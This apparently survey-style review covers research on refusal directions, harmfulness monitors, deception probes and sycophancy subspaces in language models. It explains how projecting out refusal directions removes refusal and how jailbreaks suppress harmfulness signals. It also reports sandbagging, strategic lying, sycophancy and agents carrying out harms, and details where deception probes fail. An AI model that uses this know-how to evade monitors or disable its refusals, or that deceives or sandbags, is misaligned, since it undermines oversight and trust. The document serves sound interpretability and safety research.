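Several directions can each stop refusal when removed and cause it when added. Suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Harmful requests produce the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 0). Projecting out the first coordinate of a harmful request leaves (0, 1), which adds up to 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to the first coordinate of a harmless request gives (2, 0), so the model refuses. The same holds for the second coordinate and for every direction between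 the two.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for regions like this in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They require a refusal direction to have two properties:

- Adding more of it steadily raises the chance of refusal.
- Projecting it out makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its responses to harmless ones.

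A refusal cone is a set of directions that all have these properties. It consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where b₁ to bₙ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. A subspace would also allow negative values of λ. It would then contain the opposite of each refusal direction, and adding that opposite makes refusal less likely. A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one is shaped like the corner of a room.

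Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked them by sampling 256 directions from each cone. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects weakened sharply beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore better read as the highest number of dimensions at which the search still succeeded than as the true number of dimensions of refusal.

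A cone also doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms for refusal. In the example above, every direction in a quarter of the plane passes the test, even though refusal depends on only one sum.

### Representational independence

One might expect two refusal directions at right angles to be independent. If r and v are at right angles, projecting v out of an activation x leaves its extent along r unchanged:

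r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x

But this holds only at the point of the edit. Later layers compute new values from the edited activation, and these can change its component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found a second refusal direction at right angles to the usual difference of averages. Projecting out either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

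cos(x, λ) = cos(x′, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x″, μ)

Here x is the normal activation, x′ is the activation when μ is projected out at every layer, and x″ is the activation when λ is projected out instead. Removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is expressed, even after the edit has affected later layers.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that came close to this standard. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, but less than the one found before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which they take as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

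The directions may instead be separate inputs to one decision. In the two-coordinate example, neither coordinate influences the other, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one, but the model still makes only one decision, by comparing the sum with 1.5. Two directions can therefore be representationally independent, meaning that the model can express them separately, without controlling different behaviors. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimized all their directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

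### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied what the refusal direction represents. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request.

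Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. By the end of the prompt, these requests had moved toward the other requests that the model answered. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of only about 0.1, but they come from different tokens, which could account for some of the angle between them.

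Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the request was to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

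This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of harm, but weaker evidence about the refusal direction. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to push the model toward "No" whatever the request, so the answer no longer shows whether the model's assessment of harm has changed. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The reply conceded that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words associated with refusal.

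Other experiments also separate recognizing harm from refusing. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe could detect harmful intent from a model's intermediate activations, but changes to the later computation could still reverse whether the model responded safely. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the refusal mechanism in several models and found that strongly amplifying the signal for harm did not restore refusal.

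An overseer has good reason to monitor a model's harmfulness signal rather than its refusal signal. The refusal signal is likely to be low in the most worrying case, when the model is about to answer a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal.

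They used it to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of prompts to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Because all of these prompts were harmful, the 75% is a recall figure and doesn't measure false alarms. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) also reports that a harmfulness detector built on a model's internal activations outperforms open guard models, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

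The harmfulness signal also has weaknesses. It varies more between categories of risk than refusal does, so a monitor trained on one category may miss another, and some attacks suppress it. *HARC* (2026) compares three jailbreaks. While the model processed the prompt, one left the harmfulness signal intact, another drove it below zero, and the third suppressed both harmfulness and refusal. Once the model began to respond, both signals recovered strongly under the first two attacks and reached a moderate level under the third. The recovery came too late for the model to change course, but a monitor that tracked the signals during the response might still have caught the harm.

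Such a monitor also depends on how well the model distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones. *SEAM* (2026) compared what computer-operating agents did with what they answered when asked whether to stop. Agents that reasoned before acting carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had said to stop when asked. Without reasoning, agents said to stop on 62% to 73% of harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of closely matched harmless ones. *SEAM* measured answers rather than activations, but if the activations separated harmful tasks from harmless ones no better than the answers did, a monitor reading them would raise far too many false alarms.

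### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline requests that are harmless but impossible, incomplete or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions and to do things that require a body. The cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs are almost at right angles. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals for lack of ability or information.

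Topic may account for some of these differences. Most of the directions come from comparing a different set of refused prompts with the same set of harmless ones, so each direction can reflect the topic of its refused prompts as well as the model's reason for refusing them. With only 32 prompts on each side, sampling error could also lower the cosines.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to reduce this problem. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, and another for that of a real person, which it shouldn't reveal. Each had a similar counterpart that the model could properly answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.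 About 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length therefore lay along the direction halfway between them.

Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge. Probes trained on refusals for lack of knowledge were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, when guessing would give about 50%. A monitor trained on one kind of refusal can thus fail on another, even though the average directions of the two kinds are similar.

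Son and colleagues suggest that a model's computation first produces a general refusal and then the grounds for it. The part of the activations specific to each kind of refusal becomes pronounced only near the end of the computation. Adding the part specific to knowledge-based refusals made an example response emphasize uncertainty more, while adding the part specific to safety-based refusals made it emphasize safety more.

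*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 11 models, the direction for recognizing that a question can't be answered had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction. But those models almost never simply refused the unanswerable questions, whereas Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six of their models had refused. The two results can be reconciled if recognizing a reason to refuse is separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues found this separation between recognizing harm and refusing.

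### Many directions, one control

The 11 kinds of refusal have different directions, but steering with them has similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refuses half of each set. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on both sets. The main difference was in how the model refused. Some directions made it stress that it wasn't human, and others made it express confusion or cite the law.

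Any two directions will look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so weaker steering is more informative. At lower strengths, the directions for most non-safety refusals took effect slightly more gradually, but they still raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left refusal at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones, almost unchanged from the level without steering.

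Sparse autoencoders suggest why the directions usually act alike. The different kinds of refusal share a small core of features, and each adds features of its own. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part c and a specific part t of the same length, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine between any two directions is then

(c·c) / (c·c + t·t) = 1/2

which is in the middle of the range that the researchers measured. Steering along either direction adds the same amount of c, so if c determines whether the model refuses, both have the same effect on the refusal rate. The specific parts can still change the explanation the model gives.

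Projecting one refusal direction out of another removes only half of what they share. This may be why removing the direction for one kind of refusal often leaves other kinds partly intact.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions and measured how often an intervention changed the behavior as intended while keeping the response coherent. The steering dimensionality is the number of dimensions at which this success rate stops improving for both adding and removing refusal.

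Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to control refusals that come from safety training in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Several different directions worked about equally well, as the cone results would suggest. They also tested what they call refusal in general contexts, such as declining to compare nuclear fission and fusion after an instruction to refuse every request. Even five dimensions could not reliably control this behavior, because removing them was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's responses incoherent. Removing the safety-refusal subspace also had little effect on refusal in general contexts.

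The result shows that the safety direction doesn't control everything that reads like a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusal in general needs many dimensions. A model that declines because it was told to is also following an instruction, so the extra dimensions may belong to instruction-following. Wang and colleagues also derived the general subspaces from completed responses and the safety subspaces from prompts alone, which could affect how many dimensions each needed.

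A single direction may not account for safety refusals in every model. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports that it no longer does in larger reasoning models, although only the main direction reliably induces refusal.

### Why refusal is so concentrated

The wording of the training data may explain why one direction has so much control over refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model released with versions from several stages of training. When a model learns to begin its response with a particular word, training pushes its activation toward that word's output vector. If most refusals in the training data begin with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for very different harmful prompts in nearly the same direction.

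Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank. This is the total squared length of a set of shifts, divided by their squared length along the line where it is greatest. Like the participation ratio, it is 1 when all the shifts lie on one line and higher when they spread evenly over several. For the opening words themselves, it reduces to a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

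The shifts that harmful prompts produced in OLMo's activations had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3, even with 60 prompts. The stable rank is 2 if half the refusals begin with the same word.

Labunets tested the explanation by training copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different opening words. More varied openings produced shifts with a higher stable rank, and projecting out a single direction then had less effect on refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that wrongful refusals of harmless requests also spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

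Labunets tested only one small model and did not try removing several directions at once. But if the explanation holds for larger models, the number of directions refusal occupies depends partly on how developers word their training examples. Two models that refuse the same requests could then have quite different refusal subspaces.

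## Is there one deception subspace or many?

A refusal is usually obvious from its text, but a deceptive answer can match an honest one word for word. Researchers who train deception probes therefore have to decide what to label as deceptive, and their different choices account for some of the disagreement over whether deception has a single subspace.

### False statements, lies and intent to mislead

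Studies of deception mix three targets: statements that are false, statements that the model believes are false, and attempts to mislead someone. Each can occur without the others, as a few cases show.

| Case | False | Believed false | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misremembers a date | Yes | No | No |
| A model writes a liar's lines for a play | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model hides a product's fault by listing only its strengths | No | No | Yes |
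| A model denies knowing something to win a negotiation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate lies from mistakes by first measuring what a model believes. They ask it about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat consistent answers as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, and count its statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Their definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement. They build this intent into the scenarios and don't check for it in each response.

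Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025) doubt that a scenario can guarantee that a model intends to deceive, because the model may treat the scenario as fiction. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which the president asks a secret service agent about a security breach. Gemini's reply described the agent's posture and expression, as a story would. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, persuading it otherwise was very hard, so its false answers about its identity may not have been lies.

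Smith and colleagues also point out that deceptive behavior need not have a common internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing that tactic anywhere. Its search may simply produce each such move separately. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a language model's deceptions have more in common internally than these moves do.

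### A probe for the intent to deceive

Much of the recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They wanted a probe for the intention to deceive, so they built pairs of training examples that differ only in the instruction. In each pair, one system prompt tells Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the model's response is the same true fact.

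The researchers cut the last five tokens of the fact. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the response stops at "The blue whale is the...", before the model commits to "largest" or "smallest". A logistic regression probe then learns to predict which instruction preceded the response from the activations at the remaining response tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) explains that the probe is never applied to the system prompt tokens, because they contain the words "honest" and "deceptive" and would make the task trivial.

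Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on much richer situations. In one, the model trades on an insider tip and then has to account for the trade to its manager. In another, it sandbags, deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the resulting AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

The probe transfers impressively from a few hundred simple facts, but the activations at the response tokens carry information from the system prompt, so it may partly detect an instruction to pretend. Natarajan and colleagues note that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. The insider-trading test is better evidence because nobody tells the model to lie, although Smith and colleagues object that the model is still playing a trading bot called Alpha.

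### Different probes for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets, with much weaker results. The probe with the original prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and on sandbagging it scored 0.518, barely better than guessing. They then trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices mattered. The pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the subject of the training facts explained 2.5% and the choice among three layers 2.7%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the prompts explained 71.0%.

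They next wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best of the specialized probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The second figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the probe for each dataset after seeing how it performed on that dataset. In a fairer test, they picked the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all the probes again on the other half. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. On these, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 kinds expected by chance, and it beat the original probe for 12 kinds.

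The largest gain was on a part of MASK that pressures models to contradict facts they know. The original probe scored 0.374 there, meaning that more often than not it ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. In one case, it flagged a truthful answer about known software faults from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same data. Reversing the original probe's scores would have given 0.626, so some of the improvement comes from correcting the direction of the ranking.

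The 16 probes don't necessarily correspond to 16 subspaces, however. When the researchers grouped the probes by how closely their scores agreed, they fell into four clusters. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, for example, gave very similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues take the strong effect of the prompts as a sign that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the effect would also be strong if the probes responded to other differences between the prompts, such as the kind of character each prompt describes.

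In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) instead varied the lies in the training data. They added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three to a standard training set, and tested the probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. No single category was best in every test, and the mixture was never best. For example, omissions were the most useful for detecting lies about hazardous knowledge with probes on the deeper of the two layers tested, but fabrications were better for detecting a model that misrepresents what it is.

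In one of their tests, nearly all the probes ranked lies and honest answers backwards when the lie was a false denial of knowing how to do something dangerous. They scored between 0.12 and 0.19, although a probe trained on part of the same test data reached about 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way from a direct fabrication, but the scores don't require that conclusion. The lies in this test are denials and the honest answers are admissions, so a probe that had learned to associate a cautious tone with honesty would also rank them backwards.

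In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave probes access to increasing numbers of layers in four open models. The extra layers did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie missing from their training data.

The same kind of deception can also produce different probe scores in different models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used probes in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to look for models that were hiding their abilities. One model, Cedar, had clearly raised deception scores. Another, Oak, scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when it received a password that made it perform normally.

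### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training data for deception probes comes from models following instructions to deceive, while a deployed model that deceives will usually do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, then asked a question about the fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive. Others gave it only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had deceived.

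At layer 35, the average shifts from honest to deceptive responses in the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Squaring these cosines gives the share of each shift's squared length that lies along the other, which is 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The two settings therefore share a real component, but most of each shift is specific to its setting.

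Probes transferred better one way than the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |

The gap was much wider when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labeled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly labeled 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

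Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious ones. A probe trained on instructed deception may also rely on traces of the instruction, which are missing when the model deceives unprompted. A developer with few examples of spontaneous deception might still do better to train on those than on many instructed lies, although this evidence comes from one model and from scenarios written by another model.

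Directions from instructed deception generally worked better for steering than directions from spontaneous deception. Subtracting an instructed-deception direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. There were few fabrications, and the high rate for random directions suggests that many of them were easy to disrupt.

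### A spectrum of truth directions

Two probes may have something in common even if they transfer poorly to each other's data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some directions that track truth across many subjects, some across a few, and some in only one. A probe trained on one subject may combine all of these, because nothing in its training data favors the general ones.

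They tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. They added two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In what they call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies because they go against what the user asked for.

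Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. Under the expectation-inverted labeling, that score fits neither a probe that tracked literal truth, which would score near 0, nor one that tracked violations of the user's expectations, which would score near 1.

A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each one. So at least one direction works across all these kinds of truth and lying, even though training on a single kind doesn't find it. However, the joint probe had seen examples of everything it was tested on, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still evade a broadly trained detector. Mixing training data may have failed to help Moustafa and colleagues because their mixture contained none of the kinds of lie used in their tests.

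Ying and colleagues used repeated projection, as Malik and ElSherief did for personas, to separate the general directions from the specific ones. They found five general directions with probes trained on all the data, then removed directions shared by only some of the subjects. Probes trained on what was left could still detect truth in their own subject but did little better than chance on the others.

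Ying and colleagues also found a measure of angle that accounts for which probes transfer. If a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations (which records how much they vary in each direction), the measure is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The weighted cosine gives little weight to differences between the probes along directions in which the activations barely vary. Suppose the probes have weight vectors a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the two activation coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite probes. The weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.83, because the second coordinate hardly affects either probe's scores.

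The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this result less surprising. If one probe separates honest from deceptive examples and another gives similar scores, the second must separate them too. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target data, so developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will detect a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine between two deception probes is poor evidence that they detect different things.

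The general directions may be useful only for reading a model's state, not for steering it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along most of the subject-specific directions, the model favored correct answers to factual questions over incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction had the opposite effect. Both effects were small, and the general direction was at a disadvantage because it also reflected sycophancy, which has little to do with factual recall.

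Training a model to be an assistant also seems to move these directions apart. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Finding the part that transfers

If a probe's training data already contains the general signal, it should be possible to improve the probe by restricting what it can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which the model has a reason to lie. The probe scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

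They then ran PCA on the role-play activations, kept the first 100 components and searched for a subset that transferred to a new task. The search started with no components, repeatedly added the one that most improved the score on that task, and stopped when no addition raised the score by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, and only the choice of components used labeled examples from the new task. They measured the result on examples held out from the search.

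| Components available to the probe | Labels from the new task? | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| About 15, chosen by search | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19, chosen by a language model | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The searched subsets came close to probes trained directly on the new tasks, which scored 0.87 to 0.95. Choosing the same number of components by largest variance did much worse, as did choosing them by largest weight in the role-play probe. Most of the signals that best identified deception in role-play therefore did not carry over to the new tasks.

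The last row is the more practical test because a monitor for unknown kinds of deception can't use labeled examples of them. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play responses, described how the two groups differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Choosing components by these ratings closed 78% of the gap to the searched subset for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

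These results are good evidence that role-play shares something with each of the other tasks, but weaker evidence that all deception shares one subspace. The search chose a different subset of components for each of three test sets (the third was another insider-trading test), and only five components appeared in more than one subset.

### Persona coordinates

A developer could also choose the subspace before collecting any examples of deception, using the characters that a model can play. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) adapts the method behind the Assistant Axis. For deception, a model answers ten questions about what to disclose, such as whether a project handover should mention past mistakes. It answers them as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and as seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower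 and an archivist. For sycophancy, the paper uses five flattering characters, including a yes-man, and five blunt ones, including a critic.

The first principal component of the characters' average activations separates the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. The sycophantic and blunt characters separate in the same way. The researchers classify new responses with a probe trained on the positions of activations along the first three components.

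They tested these probes on five deception and five sycophancy datasets, training on one dataset and testing on another. The three-number probe beat a probe trained on the full activations in most pairs, but sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. One would expect this, because a probe with only three inputs has little capacity to fit the quirks of a dataset. Fitting those quirks helps a probe on that dataset but hurts its performance on others.

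The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and the persona coordinates improved transfer most between clusters. Three of the five datasets come from the same benchmark, so the split may partly reflect how researchers collected the data. Mahadik and Skapars combined the deceptive and sycophantic characters into one set of coordinates, which improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. This suggests that the two modes share some structure.

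These results all come from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each sycophancy test set has only 22 to 40 examples. Larger models may represent the same characters differently.

### Why a good probe can point the wrong way

When a probe fails on new data, a probe trained on that data usually works, so the activations do contain the information needed to detect deception. The original probe fails because many directions separate its training examples, and training finds one that doesn't separate the new examples.

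Jayabahu demonstrates this in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the correct bit and rivals the wrong one, until it answered every rival falsely in the tests.

With an ally, the true bit and the bit the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained on allies to read the truth gets the same labels as one trained to read the required answer. With a rival, the two bits are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. The ally-trained probe's AUROC on rivals was 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

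A probe trained on both allies and rivals read the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. This probe had about twice as many training examples, some with labels from rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two meanings. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may be reading a copy of it. Still, the result shows that a truth probe's failure is not evidence that the activations no longer contain the truth.

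Ordinary validation can miss the problem. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally examples under different system prompts. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally examples, but on the same rival examples one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

A developer can rule out a wrong direction by adding examples that it misclassifies, such as honest statements by characters who have a reason to lie, or false statements in stories that mislead nobody. This works only for confusions the developer has thought of. Probes for deception may therefore keep failing on new kinds of lies, even if the activations contain the information needed to detect them.

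## Is sycophancy a single mode?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Researchers have to decide what to label, as they do for deception, but the choice is harder for sycophancy because agreeing with a user is fine when the user is right. Differences in labeling may explain why ordinary probes transferred poorly between two clusters of sycophancy datasets in Mahadik and Skapars's tests.

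### False agreement, correct agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviors. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 = 5 and ask what the model thinks.

- Sycophantic agreement means repeating a false claim like this one.
- Genuine agreement means repeating a claim that is true.
- Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, for example as "brilliant", whether or not the claim is true.

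The researchers used one arithmetic dataset and eight datasets of short factual statements, for example about which country a city is in. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They introduced the user as a professor so that any praise for simple work, such as subtracting 12 from 18, would be excessive.

For each behavior, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on all other responses from its average on responses that showed the behavior, then found the main direction shared across the nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (8 degrees apart) in layers 2 to 10. It fell to 0.07 (86 degrees) by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed more than 78 degrees from both at every layer. Four other models, with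 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The widening angle doesn't require a special direction for sycophancy. Suppose the activations have one component, a, for whether the response agrees with the user, and another at right angles to it, t, for whether the response is true. With equal numbers of true and false responses that agree and disagree, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to a + t, and the direction for sycophantic agreement to a − t. The cosine between them is

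(a·a − t·t) / (a·a + t·t)

This is 0.99 if t is 7% as long as a, and 0.07 if t is 93% as long. The measured angles would therefore follow if the model represented agreement in its early layers and computed whether the answer was true only later. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

They also tested whether they could change each behavior separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the other two behaviors by no more than about 1 point each. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

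The results for agreement are weaker evidence of separation than they appear, because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Strengthening sycophantic agreement couldn't raise genuine agreement, and weakening genuine agreement could hardly lower sycophantic agreement, even if both relied on the same mechanism. A harder test on questions about common misconceptions avoids part of this problem, since the model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers. Steering changed that rate by only 3 to 5 points but changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points, so the two seem separable, though steering gives only weak control.

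The distinction between genuine and sycophantic agreement also depends on whether the user is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreement should instead be judged by the evidence the model has at the time, so a model should sometimes accept a credible source that turns out to be wrong. When they removed a small set of weights that supported deference to users' false beliefs, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. So two kinds of agreement can have different directions and still depend on some of the same weights.

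### Facts, opinions and expressions of doubt

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divide false agreement further. In their conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase like "That's completely incorrect." The model then either gives in or holds its position. They trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on both, reading the activations after the model's reply.

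| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts: AUROC on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions: AUROC on opinions / facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Classifier that reads only the text: AUROC on facts / opinions | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe that tells the two kinds of sycophancy apart: AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 |

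Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions look like nearly the same mode in Gemma but like two modes in Llama. The steering results support this. In Gemma, the direction for facts and the direction for opinions each changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally. In Llama, the direction for opinions changed sycophancy about opinions by 59 points, while the direction for facts changed it by 19.

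In the last row of the table, a probe separates the two kinds of sycophancy perfectly, even in Gemma, where their directions nearly coincide. This is weak evidence that they are distinct modes, because one set of conversations is about facts and the other about opinions, so the probe can succeed by detecting the subject. The other Gemma probes barely outperform the text classifier, so they may also be detecting features of the text, such as the phrase "You're absolutely right."

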